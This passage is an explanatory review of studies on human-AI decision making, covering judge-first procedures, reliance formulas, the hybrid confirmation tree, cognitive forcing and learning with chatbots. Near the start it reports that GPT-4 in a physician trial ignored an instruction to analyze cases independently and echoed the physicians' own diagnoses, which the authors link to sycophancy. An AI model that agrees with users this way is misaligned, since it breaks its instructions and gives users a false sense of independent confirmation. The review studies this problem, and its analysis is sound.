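In all these experiments, the AI's advice was the same whatever the user thought, but a chatbot's advice can depend on what the user has told it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 American physicians who diagnosed written cases with a specially instructed version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. One group gave the case to the AI and read its analysis before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the chat with the case and could revise them. The AI offered both groups a comparison of its reasoning with theirs.

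Two graders scored the cases without knowing which group each answer came from. Physicians averaged 75 percent working alone, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85 percent when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher, a statistically reliable difference.

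Physicians who answered first were still willing to revise their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They had to confirm or change each answer after seeing the advice, as did the face-matching participants but not the veterinary radiologists.

Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it often didn't. They took 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three appeared 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen the physician's answers and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. The check was small, and the researchers decided on it after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the gap in diagnoses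 is too large to be due to sampling chance.

So a first judgment can anchor the AI as well as the person who makes it. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who suspects pneumonia, tells the AI so, and then finds pneumonia on its list of diagnoses may take this as confirmation, although the AI might not have listed it if she hadn't mentioned it. Her first answer has made the AI's opinion less independent, when the procedure is meant to do the opposite.

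The trial took place in the winter of 2024 to 2025, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. Software could also remove the problem by withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished its own analysis. The AI that flagged findings for the veterinary radiologists never received their answers, so it could not have echoed them.

### Less reliance or more selective reliance

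If judging first makes people more selective, it should widen the gap between how often they side with the AI when it is right and how often they side with it when it is wrong. The published results of the experiments with veterinary radiologists and with faces are detailed enough to calculate this gap for each procedure. For the radiologists, the figures cover only the findings on which experts tend to agree, because the correct answers are most trustworthy for those findings.

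| Experiment and procedure | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, concurrent | 96% | 38% | 58 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues, judge-first | 94% | 34% | 60 points |
| Kokje and colleagues, concurrent | 94% | 28% | 66 points |
| Kokje and colleagues, judge-first | 96% | 38% | 58 points |

Judging first lowered the radiologists' agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts, as one would expect if they simply used the AI less. Face-matching participants who judged first agreed more with both, and the increase was larger for wrong advice. Neither experiment shows that judging first made people better at telling good advice from bad, though with so few wrong predictions, a modest improvement or decline could have been missed.

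Studies of how judging first affects overall accuracy have had mixed results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen found that laypeople made slightly better predictions when they predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction than when they saw it at once. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in a similar experiment in 2021. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues found that participants were more accurate when a simulated AI went first. Their participants were 12 radiologists, who read knee scans with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, and 44 heart doctors and trainees, who read electrocardiograms with one that was right 70 percent of the time. Mixed results are to be expected if judging first mainly changes how much people rely on the AI, because relying on it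 less helps or hurts depending on how often it is right and how good the user is without it.

Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. This result is compatible with either account, since people who use an AI less will also follow less of its wrong advice.

How the software handles disagreement between the user and the AI may matter more than whether the user answers first. Among the people who answered first, the veterinary radiologists did not have to make a second decision, and they almost always left their answers alone. The face-matching participants and the physicians had to make a second decision, and they often changed their answers. None of these studies tested both designs with the same people and task, so expertise or the number of questions per case could also explain the difference. A direct test would have radiologists judge every scan first,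 then require half of the radiologists to confirm or change each answer that differs from the AI's.

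## When judging first raises accuracy and when it lowers it

For a decision with two options, a short formula shows when relying less on an AI's advice raises accuracy and when it lowers it.

### The break-even ratio

Let a be the AI's accuracy. Let c be how often users end up with the AI's answer when it is right, and o how often they end up with it when it is wrong. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so:

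accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Both rates matter because accuracy can vary widely at the same overall level of reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow an AI two-thirds of the time when it is right two-thirds of the time. They could be right on every case, if they override exactly the AI's mistakes, or on only a third, if they override it only when it is right.

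Judging first costs a times the fall in c, and it gains (1 − a) times the fall in o. It therefore raises accuracy only if:

fall in o ÷ fall in c > a ÷ (1 − a)

The invented reader used an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Judging first lowered how often she followed its wrong advice (o) from 70 to 30 percent, and how often she followed its right advice (c) from 95 to 82.5 percent. Because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, her accuracy would have risen only if the drop in o had been more than 4 times the drop in c. It was 3.2 times as large, so her accuracy fell.

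| AI accuracy | Points o must fall for each point c falls |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 92.5% | 12.3 |
| 99% | 99 |

The ratio rises quickly with the AI's accuracy because a better AI makes fewer mistakes for the user to catch and gives more right answers for her to reject. An AI that is 75 percent accurate gives three right answers for every wrong one. The face-matching AI, at 92.5 percent, gave more than twelve. The concurrent group in that experiment had an o of 28 percent. If judging first had reduced o to zero without changing c, accuracy would have risen by only 2.1 points, and a 2.3-point fall in c would have cancelled the gain.

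Both rates actually rose in that experiment, so the test is reversed. Following the AI more raises accuracy if o rises by less than 12.3 points for each point that c rises. It rose by about 5 points for each point of c, so the judge-first group made fewer mistakes overall. Among the veterinary radiologists both rates fell, o by roughly 4 points and c by roughly 2. With an AI that is 94 percent accurate, judging first would have raised accuracy only if o had fallen by more than about 16 points for each point that c fell, and it fell by only about 2.

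The formula counts every mistake equally, but hospitals don't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated from the decisions of 227 professional radiologists that these radiologists typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. If an AI's mistakes are all missed findings, and a radiologist who rejects its right answers only raises false alarms, the ratio she needs halves, from 12.3 to about 6.2 for an AI that is 92.5 percent accurate. If the AI's mistakes are all false alarms and her own are all missed findings, the ratio doubles.

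### A worked example

The rates c and o depend on both how good the user's first answer is and what she does when the AI contradicts it. An example with invented numbers shows the two separately. An AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a radiologist working alone is right 70 percent of the time. The radiologist judges first, and when the AI contradicts her, she switches to its answer in 50 percent of the cases where it is right and 30 percent of those where it is wrong. Their errors are independent, so her first answer is wrong equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

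| Situation | Cases per 1,000 | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 630 | 630 |
| Radiologist wrong, AI right | 270 | 135 |
| Radiologist right, AI wrong | 70 | 49 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 814 |

The advice helps her a lot, raising her accuracy from 70 to 81.4 percent. But she would have got 900 cases right if she had accepted every AI answer without looking at the scan. By keeping her own answer, she avoided 49 of the AI's mistakes but got 135 cases wrong that it had right.

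To be more accurate than the AI, she has to keep her own answer in more cases where the AI is wrong than where it is right. There are 270 disagreements where the AI is right and 70 where it is wrong, so her rate of keeping her answer would have to be about 3.9 times as high when the AI is wrong as when it is right. She keeps it 70 percent of the time when the AI is wrong and 50 percent when it is right, a ratio of only 1.4. If she went on accepting wrong advice 30 percent of the time, she would need to accept right advice more than 82 percent of the time. Even if she never accepted wrong advice, she would reach only 83.5 percent accuracy if she still accepted right advice half the time. To pass 90 percent, she would also have to accept right advice about three-quarters of the time.

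The same switching rates work well when the radiologist and the AI are closer in skill. If both are right 80 percent of the time, she is right in as many of their disagreements as the AI is, and her slight ability to tell these cases apart raises the pair's accuracy to 83.2 percent, better than either alone. So, leaving aside any gain in skill, judging first is most likely to improve accuracy when the AI is about as good as its user.

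### Asking a second person

A first judgment can also be useful if the person who made it never sees the advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and that answer is final.

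If p is the first person's accuracy and q the second's, and all errors are independent, then:

accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × q + (1 − p) × a × q

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. For the radiologist and AI in the illustration, adding a colleague who is also right 70 percent of the time gives 0.63 + 0.049 + 0.189 = 86.8 percent. The colleague keeps the right answer in the same 49 cases as the radiologist did by herself, but sides with the AI's right answer 189 times instead of 135. If the AI and both people are right 80 percent of the time, the tree is right 89.6 percent of the time.

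The drawback is that it takes a second person's time. In the 70 percent example, she reads 34 percent of the cases, so each case takes 1.34 human readings on average. A majority vote of three such radiologists, with the third reading a case only to break a tie, would take 2.42 readings per case on average and reach 78.4 percent accuracy.

The tree is right 86.8 percent of the time, still less often than the AI, which is right 90 percent of the time. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the AI only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. Two independent people who are each right 70 percent of the time are right in about 84.5 percent of the cases where they agree, which is too low to justify overruling the AI. If each is right 80 percent of the time, they are right in 94 percent of such cases, and a tree that uses their judgments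 would beat the same AI.

### The test on ten datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with ordinary AI advice using ten datasets from published experiments, with about 42,000 judgments by 1,229 people. For each case, they formed every possible pair of answers from people who had worked without the AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared these decisions with the final answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

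| Task | Tree's gain over AI advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
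| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better every time, though the interval for its gain includes zero in four datasets. Berger and colleagues put the pooled gain at 4.45 points. More than half of the cases came from the rearrest study, which had one of the largest gains. A plain average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

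The gain came from the roughly one third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received advice adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, while the tree's second person sided with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. Because the AI was right in more of the disagreements (21 percent of all cases, against 13 percent), the second person's choices led to about 35 more correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

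So the tree raises accuracy even though it increases overreliance. Compared with people who got advice, it was right 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. That means o rose about 1.1 times as much as c, and with AIs that were right 77 percent of the time, any ratio below 3.3 raises accuracy. At the same rates, the tree would have been less accurate than ordinary advice only if the AIs had been right less than about 53 percent of the time.

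Berger and colleagues separate two reasons why people do worse with advice than they could. They may be poor at telling right advice from wrong, or they may be too reluctant to switch answers. Both were true in most of the datasets. The fake hotel reviews are the extreme case, since people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. They would have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice, even if they had not become better at judging it. Any step that makes people in that position more likely to keep their own answers will lower their accuracy.

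The tree also did worse only on hotel reviews. Four of the original experiments had versions in which the AI explained its answers. Across these 16 comparisons, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. It did worst, by 6 points, against people who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of how accurate it was. A second person who is right 51 percent of the time does barely better than chance. If errors are independent, the formula gives a tree of such people and that AI an accuracy of only about 70 percent.

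### How far the reanalysis can be trusted

Berger and colleagues assembled the tree after the experiments from answers that people had given on their own, so nobody actually used it. In a hospital, the second radiologist might guess that any scan she receives is disputed, and the first might take less care if she knows that a colleague will settle disputes.

The tree also uses more labor, because another person looks at a fifth to a half of the cases, and part of its gain may come simply from that. A fairer comparison would let people with AI advice consult a colleague just as often.

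It also doesn't compare judging first with seeing the advice alongside the case. In the rearrest, deepfake and smaller skin cancer studies, people answered before they saw the advice and could then revise. In the studies of headlines and of beer and book reviews, the advice appeared with the case, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people switched by comparing them with a separate group that had no AI. The colonoscopy doctors judged the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart. The 34 and 80 percent are therefore averages over several procedures, and we can't tell from them which procedure makes people more stubborn.

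Accuracy in the tree depends heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the weakest third of participants did 8 points better in the tree than with AI advice, and the strongest third about 2 points better. But when the second person came from the weakest third, everyone did slightly worse in the tree than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior experts as the second person, who would see only the disputed cases.

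### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The worked examples assume that errors are independent, which the ten datasets show is too generous. If errors were independent, the second person would have been equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. On the disagreements, she was right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right and 47 percent when it was wrong, so some cases are probably hard for everyone.

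In the illustration, suppose both radiologists are right 50 percent of the time when the AI is wrong and a little over 72 percent when it is right, so their average accuracy is still 70 percent. Judging first then gives 81.0 percent instead of 81.4, and the tree gives 85.6 instead of 86.8. Shared errors are a bigger obstacle to beating the AI. In an earlier test on six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points with 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments, but was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. On five of the six, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the AI's. When two people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is a weaker reason to overrule the AI.

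Users who see the advice may also not realize how much of the AI's evidence they already have. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. For example, a physician who has read a patient's test results may count them twice after seeing an AI recommendation that already takes them into account. In the model, advice helps only if the new information it brings outweighs the harm from such errors. When the AI and the person draw on much the same evidence, the person does best without the AI until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If AI keeps improving while people's use of it doesn't, the AI alone eventually outperforms the assisted person, however much or little their evidence overlaps.

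Judging first can keep the AI's flag from shaping what a radiologist sees, but it can't make the flag independent evidence, since both come from the same scan. Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists estimate the chance of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. In the best-fitting model of those who read the same patients both with and without the AI, the radiologists double counted the shared evidence by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. They also gave the prediction far too little weight, about 0.26 against 0.88 for their own view, where 1 is full weight.

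The AI's predictions improved radiologists' judgments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, so the average effect was zero. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best division of work would give most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When the AI was unsure, radiologists outperformed it, and they mostly did best without seeing its prediction.

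This matters for the break-even ratio because an AI's overall accuracy averages easy and hard cases. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time overall, 98 percent on the half of cases where it is confident and 82 percent on the other half. On the confident half, o would have to fall by 49 points for each point of c. On the uncertain half, it would have to fall by only about 4.6. A hospital could ask radiologists for a first judgment only on the uncertain scans, but they would then know from the request that the AI was unsure.

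## How struggle feels and how people rate it

People's reactions to a procedure often decide whether it is kept, so it matters how well those reactions reflect whether it works. A hospital that made its radiologists judge every scan before seeing the AI's flags would soon hear their opinions of the change. Teachers hear from students too, and Kapur's eighth graders reported that inventing solutions was hard work.

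### A physics class that students underrated

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared what students learned with what they thought they had learned. In the twelfth week of introductory physics courses at Harvard, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (objects on which the forces balance) and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. All 149 students took both kinds of class, so the researchers could compare each student with herself.

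In the lecture, the instructor explained the ideas and solved sample problems as smoothly as possible while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, students got the same handout but tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solution. So the classes differed mainly in whether students tried the problems first, much as in the comparisons of problem solving first with instruction first. But the attempts were shorter than in Kapur's lessons, and the instructor walked around asking questions and helping.

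After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the lesson materials. Test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but the feeling of learning was 0.56 lower. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class did better on the test than about 68 percent of students in a lecture, yet rated her own learning lower than about 71 percent of them did. Because the test came right after class, it doesn't measure whether the advantage lasted.

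Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for their own understanding. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. In the survey, students who thought the instructor taught effectively reported 0.51 standard deviations more learning, and once the researchers accounted for students' views of the instructor, the type of class no longer made a reliable difference to reported learning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who thinks she learned a lot will naturally call her instructor effective.

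Novices may be poor judges of their own learning. Among students who already understood more mechanics, feelings of learning matched test scores more closely. If the same is true of reading scans, an experienced radiologist's opinion of judging before seeing AI advice deserves more weight than a trainee's.

Students' attitudes can change. Near the start of another physics course that used the same active method, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the Harvard results and why a smooth lecture can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65 percent of students said their feelings about the method had improved significantly, and 75 percent said the talk had helped. Deslauriers and colleagues don't report a comparison class without the talk, so the improvement may have come from students getting used to the method.

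### Active classes that students liked

Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran an experiment very similar to the Harvard one with 146 second-year medical students, but these students felt they learned more in the active sessions. In those sessions, teams of four to six discussed multiple-choice questions about patients before the instructor explained the answers. In the lectures, the instructor talked through the same questions. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the active sessions (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.47), and their feeling of learning was 0.56 higher, a gap as large as the one at Harvard.

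The results also differed between stronger and weaker students. Students in the upper half of first-year grades scored only 0.05 higher after the active session, a difference indistinguishable from zero, but their feeling of learning rose by 0.48. Nearly all of the gain in test scores came from the lower half.

The medical students had worked in teams during their first year, while the Harvard students had little experience with fully active classes. The medical students also spent only a minute or two on each question, while the Harvard students faced problems they didn't know how to solve. Either difference could explain why only the medical students enjoyed the work, as could the polish of the Harvard lectures.

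Results from smaller or less controlled studies also vary. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in courses with little. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared students who took part in an experiment and analyzed their own data with students who only heard about the experiment and analyzed ready-made data. The first group knew more and felt more confident, but didn't rate the workshop more highly.

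In *Effect of active learning using program visualization in technology-constrained college classrooms*, 37 students filled in a worksheet of predictions to go with an animation of a computer program, and 38 only watched the animation. Making a prediction is close to recording a first judgment, and the students who did it were more likely to say that their method had helped them and that they would recommend it.

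### Anger, contempt and shame

General ratings don't distinguish a student who is annoyed by a hard problem from one who has given up on it. *Productive Failure and Student Emotions* presents it as a puzzle that productive failure helps students learn, when failure in other settings seems to provoke negative emotions that can interfere with learning.

Sinha (2021), in *Enriching problem-solving followed by instruction with explanatory accounts of emotions*, looked for these emotions in the faces of 132 university students. The students ranked four companies by success, using data on car sales and employee satisfaction, before a video lecture taught them the relevant method. They worked for 20 minutes without help, then for another 20 minutes in one of three groups. One group got hints toward poor solutions, another got hints toward a good one, and the third got no hints, as in ordinary productive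 failure. Software coded the students' facial movements 30 times a second, and Sinha matched these to 28 emotions.

The table shows the correlation between how often students showed each emotion and their later scores on questions unlike the original problem. A correlation of 1 would mean that students who showed the emotion more always scored higher, and −1 that they always scored lower. A dash means that Sinha found no reliable correlation.

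| Emotion | No hints | Hints toward poor solutions | Hints toward a good solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.38 | – | – |
| Contempt | −0.36 | −0.43 | – |
| Disgust | −0.41 | 0.41 to 0.47 | – |
| Pain | −0.39 | – | 0.35 |
| Happiness | – | −0.47 | – |

Sinha suggests that anger drives students to attack whatever is blocking them, while contempt reflects indifference to the problem. Students showed more shame when they had no hints or misleading ones than when they had good ones, but neither shame nor confusion was reliably connected with test scores in any group.

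Many of these correlations could be chance. If Sinha compared 28 emotions with three test scores in each of three groups, there were 252 correlations, and about 13 would pass the usual significance threshold even if emotions had nothing to do with learning. Sinha reports about 15. Disgust and pain went with better scores in one group and worse scores in another. The most believable result is for contempt, which went with lower scores in two separate groups.

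The software may also have misread some faces, since a student who frowns in concentration can look angry. Sinha didn't change anyone's emotions, so contempt might be a result of doing badly rather than a cause.

*Shame Regulation in Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to change how 132 students handled shame. They first induced shame by having the students recall and imagine shameful experiences and then work on a data problem designed to make them fail. Before a second attempt, some students read a tip to hold on to the shame and use it to focus, others read a tip to think about things more positively, and the rest got no tip.

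On the simplest question of the later test, students advised to keep their shame scored 0.45 standard deviations below the positive-spin group and 0.35 below the group given no tip. On the question that required transfer, they scored 0.13 and 0.28 above those groups, respectively. With equal groups of 44, a gap of at least 0.28 would occur by chance about one time in five, so it would be hard to justify making anyone feel ashamed on the basis of this result.

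### What cognitive forcing did to decisions

Buçinca and colleagues cited the Harvard experiment when they predicted that people would dislike interfaces that made them think harder. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested removing the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, it suggested the one with the next most carbohydrates.

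Participants saw 12 scored meals with one design and 12 with another. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a note when the AI was unsure. In the other three, which were cognitive forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then update their answer (a judge-first procedure), or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

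The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, immediate advice lowered participants' accuracy by 41 points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. People who saw no advice still did much better on these meals.

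Over all the meals, participants were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with immediate advice. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. The averages imply that, when it was right, participants were also right about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and about 67 percent with the forcing designs. The forcing designs improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but participants lost most of that gain by rejecting more of its correct answers. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's choice.

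The results were weaker for the whole task, which also required finding the best replacement. On wrong advice, completely correct answers rose from 3 to 9 percent, and overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably on any measure. Only about 45 to 50 people used each one, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives no reason to think that recording a judgment works better than a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own hypothesis during the wait. If people did this, the two designs would prompt similar thinking.

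### What participants thought of it

Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs | Reliable difference between the two kinds of advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| Trusts the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
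| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

Participants rated the forcing designs reliably worse only on complexity. Trust and preference were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance, and participants found the task no more difficult. They disliked having no AI far more than having to wait or answer first.

Later accounts make the dislike sound stronger. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants "disliked" the interventions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

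Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off largely on correlations. Participants who trusted the system more, or said they wanted to use it, were less accurate when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task harder were more accurate at picking the ingredient on meals where the AI was wrong. These correlations don't show that a design has to be unpleasant to protect people from bad advice.

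But these correlations could come from differences between people instead of differences between designs. Suppose two people use the same interface. One trusts computers, accepts nearly every suggestion, finds the task easy and gives the system a 5. The other checks each meal, catches some of the AI's mistakes and gives it a 3. Preference and accuracy on wrong advice would be negatively correlated even though both people used the same design.

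Another of their results fits this explanation. Participants who liked the system more were also worse at finding the ingredient when the AI was right. Overreliance can't explain that, because following correct advice gives the right answer. Perhaps careless participants gave generous ratings.

### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also used four survey questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They split participants into a high and a low half and analyzed each separately. The high half did better on the task overall, finding the right ingredient on 67 percent of meals, compared with 44 percent for the low half.

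When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised correct choices of ingredient from 8 to 29 percent in the high half and from 9 to 26 percent in the low half, and both gains were reliable. On the whole task, the high half improved from 2 to 11 percent and the low half from 3 to 6, but only the first gain was reliable. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs mainly helped people who already enjoy thinking, and they worry that such designs will widen the gap between the two groups. That may be so, but a reliable gain in one group and an unreliable gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ, and on the choice of ingredient they were nearly the same.

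The two halves differed more clearly in their ratings. In the high half, trust fell from 3.89 with immediate advice to 3.56 with the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both drops were reliable. In the low half, trust stayed at 3.93 and willingness to use the system rose from 3.73 to 3.86, which could be chance. The people who most enjoy thinking may have given the forcing designs lower ratings because they prefer to decide for themselves when a problem deserves the effort.

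Buçinca and colleagues suggest that if people who avoid effortful thinking don't object to being slowed down, a stricter design might help them without driving them away. They also propose using forcing designs only in the few cases where the designs are likely to improve the decision.

### Whether dislike is a sign of benefit

People dislike useless effort as well as useful effort, so a method that feels bad isn't necessarily working, though the Harvard result has encouraged the idea that it probably is. If hospital software made a radiologist type the patient's ID number three times before showing her the flags, she would resent it, and her readings wouldn't improve.

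Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Students expected to remember less from the second lecturer, but they remembered the same amount.

The medical students who learned more from active sessions also liked them more, so a method doesn't have to feel bad to work. Even in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the low half got 17 points better at finding the right ingredient when the advice was wrong, without trusting or liking the system any less.

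Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people use AI for writing tasks and review the AI's plan before judging its draft. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load, but participants rated the question about changing a step as more helpful. Doing both may have been counterproductive, so requiring more effort does not guarantee more careful decisions.

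Researchers have to directly measure users' accuracy with the AI and their skill without it, whatever users think of the procedure. They could also add a comparison group that does an equally tedious task requiring little thought, such as retyping an ID number. If that group caught as many of the AI's mistakes as the group that judged first, the benefit would come from slowing down, and the hospital could find a less annoying way to slow people down.

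Complaints can still point to real defects. Ten of the 17 students interviewed at Harvard worried that nobody would correct the errors they made in class. Their instructor did show everyone the full solution to each problem, but a radiologist who records a wrong first reading may never learn that it was wrong. A complaint from her would be justified, because uncorrected errors can persist.

Ratings also matter because people can stop using a system they dislike. In the meal experiment, immediate advice raised accuracy by 14 points and the forcing designs raised it by 15. Even if that extra point were real, it would disappear if about one person in 15 stopped using the AI because the forcing irritated them.

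Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects users of consumer products to abandon systems that demand effort, but thinks professionals in fields like healthcare may be more willing to put up with them. The veterinary radiologists give reason for caution, since those who answered first found the AI useful only half as often. Surveys alone can't settle this, so a hospital would also have to watch whether its radiologists keep opening the AI's findings after the first few months, and whether they start entering hasty first readings just to get past the screen.

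## Whether judging first builds skill that lasts without the AI

A radiologist who carefully records her own reading of each scan before seeing the AI's advice practices reading scans every day. She may get better at it, or at least not lose the skill, but finding out requires testing her without the AI, preferably after a delay.

Researchers have run tests like this with students who study with a chatbot and with people who make decisions with AI advice. The results for each group should be considered separately, because a method that teaches well but reduces accuracy might suit a classroom but not a hospital.

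### High school math with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave students at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4 while they practiced math. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in the fall of 2023. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's math.

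Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes three groups of students. One practiced with only their textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT with instructions to act as a math tutor. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

Students did better work while they had AI. But after losing access to GPT Base, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had only had textbooks, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. A drop of that size would lower an average exam score of 60 points to about 50. Students who used GPT Tutor avoided most of this loss. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

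GPT Tutor withheld answers, so students who got hints still had to produce the answers themselves, which may explain its success. But unlike GPT Base, it also used material from teachers, which may have made its help better, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. GPT Tutor also only avoided a loss, which doesn't show that students learn more from a chatbot that gives hints than from a textbook.

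### College students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite for an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which groups could use AI, and about 70 percent of the students who could use it did.

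Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, the students returned for a ten-question test and another essay, again without AI. Nobody had told them to expect more tests.

On the immediate test, students without AI got 56 percent right, and those with access to it scored 7 points higher, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, students without AI got 50 percent right, and the gap had narrowed to 4 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The AI group's unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. The later results are less certain, because gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 7 or 8 percent of the time if AI made no difference.

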